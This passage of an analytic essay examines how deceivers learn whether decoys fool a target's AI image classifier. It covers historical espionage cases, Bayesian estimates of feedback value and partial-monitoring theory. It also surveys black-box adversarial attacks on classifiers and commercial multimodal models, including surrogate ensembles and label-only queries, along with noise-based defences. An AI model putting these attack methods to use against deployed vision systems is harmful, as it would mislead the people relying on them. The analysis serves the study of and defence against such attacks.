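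In late 1995, CIA director John Deutch told Congress about an official damage assessment, which found that CIA officers had passed on dozens of reports from Soviet and Russian agents they knew or suspected Moscow controlled. The officers had not warned their readers, who included some of the most senior officials in the government. Deutch said that, overall, the reports led the United States to overestimate Soviet capabilities, although the assessment found little effect on weapons decisions.

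SOE's Dutch section failed to recognise that the Germans controlled its radios in the Netherlands. At the CIA, some officers doubted the agents but hid their doubts from the readers. A Soviet officer who learned that a planted report had reached the White House would have been right to call it a success, even though some of the people who handled it had not been fooled.

Ames was well placed to help with that kind of feedback. He had worked in counter-intelligence against the Soviet Union. Deutch said that he revealed how the CIA tested its agents and ran double agents, and that he handed over finished intelligence reports. Moscow could then prepare a controlled agent to pass the tests. The finished reports could show whether a planted claim had survived analysis, as decrypts had shown the British with Garbo's reports. It is less clear whether Ames could trace particular planted reports to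 their readers.

If the target finds a deceiver's feedback channel, it can close the channel, or keep it open and choose what passes through. The CIA could have used Ames against Moscow this way if it had identified him early and left him in place, because Moscow would have trusted whatever he brought. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the exposure of feedback channels among the risks planners must weigh, even in a successful deception.

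### When the deceiver misleads itself

Feedback can also be wrong when the target does nothing to hide or falsify it. Masterman thought the Germans were at least as skilled at espionage as the British, and asked why they had misjudged their agents so badly. He concluded that when they made a real blunder, the officer responsible almost always had a personal interest in the agent. Some officers made money from their agents, some gained prestige, and some only wanted to keep a comfortable post in a neutral country. An officer who reported that his best agent was a fraud might be sent to the front.

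Something similar seems to have happened at the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind a campaign known as Doppelganger. The campaign copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled them with pro-Russian stories. In 2024 journalists obtained a large set of the company's internal files. Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files in his Foreign Affairs article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) and found that when Western governments, researchers and journalists exposed the campaign, the company presented the exposure to its backers as proof of success. Rid argues that the anxious Western coverage helped the campaign more than its own forgeries did.

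The campaign aimed to change what ordinary readers in Europe and America believed, and exposure is weak evidence that it succeeded. Investigators look for forged websites whether or not anybody believes them, so exposure is about equally likely either way. It shows that the forgeries reached the investigators, who were not fooled. But press articles about an exposure are easy to collect and count, while a change in what German voters think about Ukraine is hard to measure and harder to attribute to one website.

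The files don't show whether the company's managers believed their own claims. They were writing for people who paid them, and may have known that the evidence was poor. If so, they misled their backers in the Russian government, who had to decide whether to continue the campaign.

The same incentives could affect a unit that builds decoys. If its budget depends on how many weapons its decoys attract, it has little reason to ask whether the enemy was fooled or fired only because drones are cheap.

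### Choosing how to respond

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define *counterdeception* as detecting and confirming an opponent's deception, and then negating it, reducing its effects or gaining an advantage from it. They suggest that intelligence staff who suspect a deception form a working group to reconstruct the opponent's plan, including its aims, its false story and the signs of success the opponent expects to see. The group can then look for evidence that the plan is real. The target can also use the list of expected signs to decide which of its own reactions to hide or fake.

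The manual gives a commander four choices: ignore the deception, expose it, exploit it or defeat it. Ignoring it makes sense when any response would show the opponent how the deception was detected and help them improve the next one. The staff must still base their decisions on the true situation. This can reveal that they have detected the deception, because a general who knows that the brigade in the north is fake will not send his reserve there.

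Defeating a deception means destroying or degrading the deceiver's ability to carry it out, for example by bombing the unit that operates the decoys. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to consider the indirect effects before doing this. One obvious effect is that the deceiver learns its decoys no longer work.

The deceiver learns the same thing from exposure, and more clearly than from almost any other reaction. The manual's reasons for exposing a deception anyway are that this may embarrass the opponent, weaken its position with allies or persuade it that deception is not worthwhile. These reasons depend on the opponent regarding exposure as a failure. The Social Design Agency did not, at least in what it told its backers. A government dealing with such a company might do better to remove the forged websites quietly, though readers who had already seen them would then get no warning.

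### Keeping errors secret

The simplest way to deny a deceiver feedback is to say nothing about what the software got wrong. The British government tried to deny Germany similar feedback about where its flying bombs had fallen. On 6 July 1944 Captain Gammans, a member of Parliament, asked the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, to publish more about the locations, since foreign embassies could again send messages abroad freely. Hansard's *HC Deb 06 July 1944 vol 401 c1287* (1944) records Morrison's reply that a possible leak through diplomats was no reason to publish information that would help the enemy.

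Morrison was right that a leak is usually less useful than an official list, because the enemy has to find it and decide whether to believe it. But he could not keep everything secret. London's evening papers later printed maps of where bombs had fallen in various boroughs, which Masterman says put the deception in great danger.

Secrecy also causes problems at home. When the first V-2s landed in September 1944, officials refused to say what they were, and people wondered whether gas mains were exploding. *'Flying Gas Mains'*, an academic article named after this rumour, studies rumours and morale during the V-2 attacks. An intelligence service that hides its errors can also mislead its own side. The CIA's readers could not allow for Moscow's control of the agents because nobody told them about it.

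### Delaying and varying reactions

A deceiver can most easily link a reaction to a decoy when the reaction follows within minutes. If the target waits a random time between one hour and two days before sending a drone, many other events could explain the flight. The target can also vary its reaction, sending a drone one day and waiting for a satellite another. Using different versions of a classifier in different sectors would have a similar effect, since a decoy that worked in one might fail in the next.

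Delay is a serious drawback where speed matters. A real missile launcher may have driven away by the time a delayed strike arrives, and an air-defence crew can't wait at all. Armed forces buy automated analysis largely because it is fast, so a general delay would waste much of its value. Delay suits slower work better, such as routine photography or the publication of assessments. Variation also causes problems, because units that use different models and procedures are harder to train and supply, and their results are harder to compare.

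### Checking real and false targets alike

If a target sends drones for a second look only at suspicious objects, the deceiver can tell which decoys have aroused suspicion. The target can hide this by also rechecking many objects it has no doubts about. Suppose its software finds 100 objects a day, and ten look suspicious. The target usually rechecks nine of the ten, along with nine of the other 90 for unrelated reasons. It then decides to recheck 54 of the 90, chosen at random.

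| | Usual practice | With extra random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Second looks at the 10 suspicious objects | 9 | 9 |
| Second looks at the other 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Total flights | 18 | 63 |
| Increase in the odds that a rechecked object looked suspicious | 9 times | 1.5 times |

With these invented numbers, a second look now tells the deceiver much less, but the target has to fly 3.5 times as many missions. However, some of the extra flights will find decoys that the software had accepted as real. The target could use those discoveries to measure how often its software is fooled, which would be hard to learn any other way.

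The target has to randomly choose which objects to check again. If operators skip the dull or distant ones, a deceiver who watches for long enough may notice that the remaining flights follow the operators' suspicions. Random checks also don't hide what the target does next, so if it bombs the real vehicles and spares the decoys, the deceiver learns that it told them apart.

### Pretending to be fooled

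In the manual's sense, the target exploits a deception by giving the deceiver false signs that it is working, so that the deceiver keeps spending resources on it. When the deceiver acts on those signs, the target responds in a way the deceiver did not expect. In the example of the invented brigade in the north, the general might send a few units north where the deceiver can see them and keep the rest hidden near the real attack.

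Of the four choices, this one can bring the largest gain, but it is the hardest to carry out. The general has to weaken his force a little to be convincing, and may misjudge how much he can spare. His staff must keep a false picture for the enemy and a true one for themselves, without telling many people which is which. A subordinate who sees tanks going north may think the threat there is real. Allies may think so too, and send help that the general can't refuse without explaining why.

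Software makes the pretence harder to keep up, because the target may have to leave the false brigade in databases that many units use. Other programs could then use the false entry as fact, and engineers might later train a new model on images of decoys still labelled as tanks. The target would need a separate record of what it knew to be false, and a spy or a leak could reveal that record. Blacklight, the defence against repeated queries, does not send attackers false answers, partly because doing so would also have meant extra work.

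Falsifying the signals can also endanger bystanders, as the dispute over the V-1 shows. The government would have been steering the bombs towards particular people without their knowledge or consent. Most deceptions involve a less stark choice, but a target that lets an enemy bombard a decoy position still has to consider who lives nearby.

### Why costly reactions are more convincing

A target that has seen through a deception can still fake any reaction, but it will only want to if the pretence is worth the price:

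value of seeming to be fooled > cost of the reaction to a target that is not fooled

A general risks little by saying in public that he expects an attack in the north, or by sending one drone to look, so he could do either whether or not he believed it. Sending the whole armoured reserve north on the eve of an attack in the south could lose him the battle, and deceiving the deceiver would rarely gain him enough to make up for that. If he sends the reserve, he probably believes the brigade is real, or has another good reason to want his tanks there.

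A reaction is good evidence that the deception worked only if it would have hurt a target that knew the truth. If the tanks were due to go north for repairs anyway, the general gives up nothing extra by moving them, and the move proves very little. He could also fake the move by sending dummy tanks and radio operators while leaving the real reserve where it was. He would probably not make this too easy to see, because one of the manual's maxims is that people believe evidence more readily when their own collectors have had to work for it. A movement that the deceiver glimpses through a gap in the trees may therefore be more persuasive than one on an open road.

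In autumn 1943, the British tried to judge how dangerous Germany's secret weapons would be from what the Germans stood to lose. They thought the Germans would not let Garbo stay in London if a devastating attack was coming, because that would risk his whole network. Garbo asked the Germans some careful questions. They warned him that there would be an attack, but their answers were reassuring on the whole, and the British concluded that it was not imminent and would not be much worse than earlier bombing.

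The attack did not begin until the following June. But the Germans' willingness to leave Garbo in London was weaker evidence about the weapons than it seemed. London was so large that even thousands of flying bombs were unlikely to kill any particular person, so the Germans risked less by leaving him there than the British supposed. They also had a use for an agent who could report where the bombs fell.

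## How far can indirect signals replace queries?

Even if the target fakes nothing, its reactions are weak evidence about its software, because people and chance events come between the model's output and anything an outsider can see. A small calculation with Bayes' rule, used earlier for the German questions and the invented brigade, gives a rough idea of how weak. A signal multiplies the odds that the ruse fooled the model by how many times more likely the signal is if the model was fooled than if it was not.

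### What one reaction is worth

Suppose a deceiver displays a decoy and thinks the target's model is equally likely to accept or reject it. The other figures are also assumptions, since an outsider could rarely measure the real ones:

- If the model accepts the decoy, analysts pass the finding on 70% of the time.
- Commanders act on half of the findings they receive.
- The deceiver sees 80% of those actions.
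- Whatever the model does, there is a 10% chance that the deceiver sees a similar reaction with an unrelated cause.

The first three figures multiply to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28. The deceiver sees nothing only if this chain breaks somewhere and no unrelated reaction occurs, so:

chance of a reaction if the model accepted = 1 − (1 − 0.28) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.352

If the model rejected the decoy, the chance of seeing a reaction is 0.1, because only an unrelated reaction could occur. Seeing a reaction therefore multiplies the odds that the model accepted the decoy by 0.352 ÷ 0.1 = 3.52, which raises the deceiver's belief that it did from 50% to about 78%. Seeing no reaction multiplies the odds by 0.648 ÷ 0.9 = 0.72, which lowers the belief from 50% to only about 42%.

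The deceiver learns so little from silence because it is the usual result even when the decoy fools the model. If the decoy either always fools the model or never does, three reactions in a row would raise the deceiver's belief that it works from 50% to 98%, but it would take nine silences in a row to lower that belief below 5%. Better surveillance would not help much, because analysts and commanders stop 65% of successful deceptions before they lead to any action. Even a deceiver who saw every action would still put the chance that the decoy works at 39% after one silence.

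Information theory measures such evidence in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the deceiver thinks the model accepted the decoy with probability p, its remaining uncertainty is:

uncertainty in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The deceiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model accepted the decoy. On average, 0.76 bits remain after a reaction and 0.98 after silence. Since 77% of attempts end in silence, the overall average is 0.93, so one attempt yields about 0.07 bits. A label-only query that showed whether the model accepted the decoy would yield the whole bit, almost 15 times as much. That is the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, and many queries yield less. If the painters of the striped trucks are already sure that the classifier will return "truck", they learn almost nothing when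 it does.

### How many attempts would settle the matter?

Now suppose the deceiver wants to find out whether a decoy always fools the model or never does. It displays the decoy repeatedly and counts the reactions. It will accept a 5% risk of crediting a useless decoy and a 5% risk of giving up on one that works. If the attempts are independent, a standard approximation based on the normal distribution gives the number needed:

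attempts = [1.645 × (√(0.352 × 0.648) + √(0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ (0.352 − 0.1)]² ≈ 26

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations corresponding to a 5% risk. An exact calculation shows that the deceiver needs 27 attempts and would conclude that the decoy works if it draws at least six reactions. At one display a week, that would take about half a year, whereas one label-only query would answer the same question.

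The result depends heavily on how often the target reacts for other reasons. The table changes that assumption and keeps the rest.

| Chance of an unrelated reaction | Belief after a reaction | Belief after silence | Information per attempt | Attempts needed (approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 42% | 0.13 bits | 11 |
| 10% | 78% | 42% | 0.07 bits | 26 |
| 30% | 62% | 42% | 0.03 bits | 65 |

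The approximation is poor for very rare reactions, and an exact calculation for the top row gives 15 attempts. Even so, a deceiver gains a lot by watching for something the target seldom does without a specific reason. A navy rarely closes thousands of square miles of sea to its own submarines, as Germany did over Tate's imaginary minefields, so one such order can be stronger evidence than many drone flights. But the belief after silence is the same in every row, however rare the reaction, because an unrelated reaction is equally likely whether or not the decoy worked.

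### Refining a ruse and choosing between ruses

Most attacks on classifiers refine an input one small change at a time. Suppose a new coat of paint makes a decoy fool the model in 55% of displays instead of 50%. With the figures above, the share of displays that draw a reaction rises from 22.6% to 23.9%. Even if the deceiver knew that the true rate was one of these two, it would need about 12,000 displays to tell which, with the same 5% risks. If it could read the model's label each time, it would need about 1,100. If it could read the model's scores, two pictures that differed only in the paint could be enough to show whether the paint had helped.

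A refinement attack makes hundreds or thousands of such comparisons, which no deceiver could do by watching troops or drones.

*Choosing* between finished ruses is much easier. Suppose the deceiver has two decoys and knows that exactly one fools the model. If it displays each once, picks the one that drew a reaction, and tosses a coin if both or neither did, it will pick the right one 63% of the time. With five displays of each, this rises to 83%. Those ten displays are feasible in a campaign. The deceiver doesn't need to be certain, because it has to use one of the decoys anyway and would otherwise be guessing.

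The deceiver has to be choosing among a small number of ruses. Picking the one that works from a list of four takes 2 bits of information, so with these figures the deceiver would need roughly 30 attempts to be nearly certain, even if it used every observation perfectly. Each doubling of the list adds about 15 more attempts. The list must also contain a ruse that works, since the deceiver can't learn from a few reactions how to improve two bad decoys.

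Reactions are better evidence for a deceiver who only wants the armoured reserve to move and doesn't care what the software concluded. The reserve's movement then shows directly that the ruse had the intended result, so the deceiver can choose the ruse that most often produces it.

### Learning without seeing the result

*Partial monitoring* is the mathematical theory of learning from signals when the learner never sees how well it did. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, describe it as a game played over many rounds. An opponent secretly fixes an outcome for every round before play begins. In each round the learner chooses an action, receives a signal and suffers a loss that it does not see. The learner knows in advance which signal and which loss go with each combination of action and outcome.

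The theory measures a learner's performance by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus the loss it would have had from always playing the single best action. Researchers had sorted most such games into four classes by how fast regret must grow, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. The table's descriptions follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), and its last column omits constants, which differ between games.

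| Class | What the learner faces | Growth of regret over n rounds | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It has nothing to learn | None | 0 |
| Easy | It must pay a small price for information | √n | 100 |
| Hard | It must pay a heavy price for information | n^(2/3) | About 460 |
| Hopeless | No signal shows which action is best | n | 10,000 |

In easy and hard games, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does almost as well as if it had known the best action from the start. In a hopeless game, it may never improve. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), every hopeless game has at least two actions that the learner cannot tell apart, either of which could be the best.

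A game escapes the hopeless class if it is *globally observable*. This means that, for any two actions a and b that might be best, the learner can give each combination of action and signal a numerical value so that, whatever the hidden outcome:

sum of the values over all actions = loss from a − loss from b

The learner doesn't have to work out either loss separately. It only needs the difference, which is enough to show which action is better.

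Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with a spam filter that labels each message "spam" or "not spam" and loses 1 point for a mistake. If nobody tells the filter whether its labels were right, the game is hopeless. They add a third action, "don't know", which loses c points but reveals whether the message was spam. The game is then easy if c is more than zero and at most one half, and hard if c is higher. If c is zero, the filter can play "don't know" every time without regret.

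If the general ignores his software, he reacts the same way whichever decoy fools it, so a deceiver with two decoys can't tell from his reactions which one worked. The deceiver is then in the same position as the first filter. Paying a source inside the headquarters to report what the software concluded would be like playing "don't know". The source may be expensive, but even occasional reports can make a hopeless problem learnable.

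The deceiver's problem can be hopeless even if the general does use the software. The hidden outcome then includes what the people did as well as what the model did. If people may overrule the model at any time, in any pattern, no set of values can separate a decoy that the model rejected from one that it accepted before being overruled. The deceiver can learn something only by assuming that people behave in a regular way. With the figures used above, it could then estimate:

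share of displays that fooled the model = (share that drew a reaction − 0.1) ÷ 0.252

If 23% of displays draw a reaction, the formula implies that the decoy fools the model about half the time. This assumes that unrelated reactions occur in 10% of displays. If the true rate is 20%, a useless decoy would draw a reaction in 20% of displays, and the formula would imply that it fools the model 40% of the time. More displays would make the deceiver more confident in this wrong estimate.

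The theory is better at showing whether a deceiver can learn at all than at predicting how soon. Its growth rates describe long games, so a deceiver who gets 20 rounds may not benefit from the game being easy.

### Practising on surrogate models

A deceiver can do without most feedback by refining its decoys on its own surrogate model, which it can query secretly and as often as it likes. It can then save the few signals it gets from outside for choosing among the refined decoys. Researchers have tested similar combinations on image classifiers, though with much better feedback than a deceiver would have.

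In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used one surrogate model to attack five other models. They used the surrogate to choose changes to a picture, then used the target model's scores both to judge those changes and to make the surrogate behave more like the target. For one target, InceptionV3, an attack without a surrogate needed 875 queries on average. A fixed surrogate reduced this to 296, and updating the surrogate reduced it to 244. Most of the saving therefore came from starting with a reasonable surrogate.

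*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of queries much further by using 20 surrogates. The method makes a picture that fools a weighted mixture of the surrogates. If the picture fails on the target, the method changes the weights and makes another. It needs very few queries because it adjusts only 20 weights instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

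Another version of the attack was designed for targets that return only labels. The attacker prepared a list of altered pictures in advance, using another model as a practice target, and tried them in order until one worked. This fooled five of six models almost every time. The sixth, a vision transformer, had a very different design from most of the surrogate models. The first picture on the list fooled it in 18% of cases, and trying the whole list fooled it in 63%.

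| Experiment | Surrogates | Feedback from the target model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, any wrong label | 1 | None | 44–69% |
| Same models | 1 | 146–514 sets of scores on average | 97–99.9% |
| Cai and colleagues, one chosen wrong label | 20 | 1.8–3 sets of scores on average | 96–99.7% |
| Same attack, hardest model | 20 | Labels for a prepared list | 63% |

The prepared list is the closest of these to choosing among ruses, but it depends on the attacker seeing at once which picture worked. With the assumed figures, a deceiver who went through a list of decoys and stopped at the first reaction would pass over a working decoy 65% of the time. If none of the decoys worked, the deceiver would still see about one reaction for every ten decoys displayed, and would stop at a useless one.

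Refining an attack with labels alone still takes many queries, even with help from surrogates. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how large a change to the picture their attack needed after 1,000 to 20,000 queries. Against one model, the attack needed a smaller change after 2,000 queries with a surrogate than after 5,000 without one. Against a transformer, a single surrogate of an older design only reduced the average change after 5,000 queries from 20.7 to 16.5. Adding a second surrogate with a more similar design reduced it to 7.3. A deceiver who doesn't know what kind of model the target uses can't be sure of choosing a surrogate that similar.

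Some recent attacks use no feedback. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using three openly available models, then showed them to ten leading commercial models that can read images. On average, 77% of attempts made the commercial model respond as if it had seen a different picture, chosen by the attacker. Two earlier methods using the same three open models succeeded 36% and 44% of the time. For a deceiver who cannot query the target, this improvement probably matters more than any method that needs fewer queries.

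However, the success rate depends partly on how success is defined. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that, under a strict threshold, its attack succeeded against six closed models 18% to 54% of the time. The attacks in both papers altered digital files, so neither paper shows that a painted decoy would still fool a model when photographed from a satellite.

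Lee and colleagues note that the surrogate's training data must also closely resemble the target's. A deceiver could plausibly obtain such data for ordinary photographs, but less plausibly for classified radar images. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) avoids the problem by training a surrogate on the target model's outputs, and proves that under certain assumptions this will produce an adversarial example within a fixed number of steps. The deceiver cannot use this guarantee because it doesn't have those outputs.

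### Noisy answers and biased answers

Even slightly unreliable answers can spoil a search. Query attacks assume that each answer is for the exact picture the attacker sent, and Byun, Go and Kim (2021) break this assumption by adding a little random noise to every incoming picture. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, they report that this disrupted most of the attacks they tried while hardly reducing the model's accuracy.

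*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) explains why a little noise is enough to disrupt these attacks. An attacker compares the answers to two nearly identical pictures, so noise about as large as the difference between the pictures can reverse the result. A deceiver comparing responses to a decoy from day to day has the same problem, but changing sky conditions disturb the pictures much more.

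An attacker can reduce random noise by sending more queries and averaging the answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* therefore proposes adding a deliberate, consistent bias to the scores, which averaging doesn't remove. The defence keeps the correct top label and changes the scores only slightly, but in a way that makes changes to the input that hurt the attack seem to help it. Since the top label stays the same, this should not mislead an attacker who uses only labels.

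A deceiver's indirect signals can contain both random error and bias. Weather and chance patrols cause mostly random error, which averages out over enough attempts. An analyst who distrusts every report from one sector introduces bias, as does a target that stages its reactions, and more observations won't correct either.

None of these attacks involved slow feedback. Both Cai and colleagues and Ma and colleagues let the attacker see each answer before choosing the next query, which a deceiver who waits weeks for each reaction can seldom do.

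### When the target changes

The estimate of 26 attempts assumes every attempt tests the same model and the same people under similar conditions. Much of the research makes a similar assumption. In the game that Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse, the opponent fixes every outcome before the first round, so it can't react to what the learner does. Suya and colleagues' classification of attacks leaves out target models that change over time. But Nie and colleagues give frequent updates as one reason an attack may fail on a newer version.

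Suppose one reaction has raised the deceiver's belief to 78%, and each update, even one unrelated to the decoy, has a 30% chance of reversing the model's response to it. After one update the belief should fall to 61%, and after two to 54%, barely higher than before the reaction. If the owner updates the model every month, a deceiver who displays one decoy a week will never make 26 attempts against the same version.

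The target's analysts can also change their behavior, sometimes because of the deception attempts themselves. Suppose they find a few fakes and start passing on 35% of the model's findings instead of 70%. A decoy that still fools the model every time will now draw a reaction in 23% of displays instead of 35%. A deceiver who doesn't know about the change would put the 23% into the formula above and conclude that the decoy now fools the model only half the time. It might then redesign a decoy that still fools the model, when reactions fell because the analysts had become suspicious.

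Attempts made close together may not be independent either. If ten decoys stand in the same field, a satellite may photograph them all in one pass, and one analyst may check them all in the same hour. If she spots one fake, she may reject all ten. If she accepts the first, she will probably accept the rest, so the deceiver learns little more from ten decoys than it would from one.

The deceiver could spread its attempts over many months and several sectors, which would make them more independent and less likely to arouse suspicion. But the target would then have more time to update its model, and different sectors may use different versions. If the deceiver hurries instead, the target's analysts can compare several similar decoys while they still remember the previous one.
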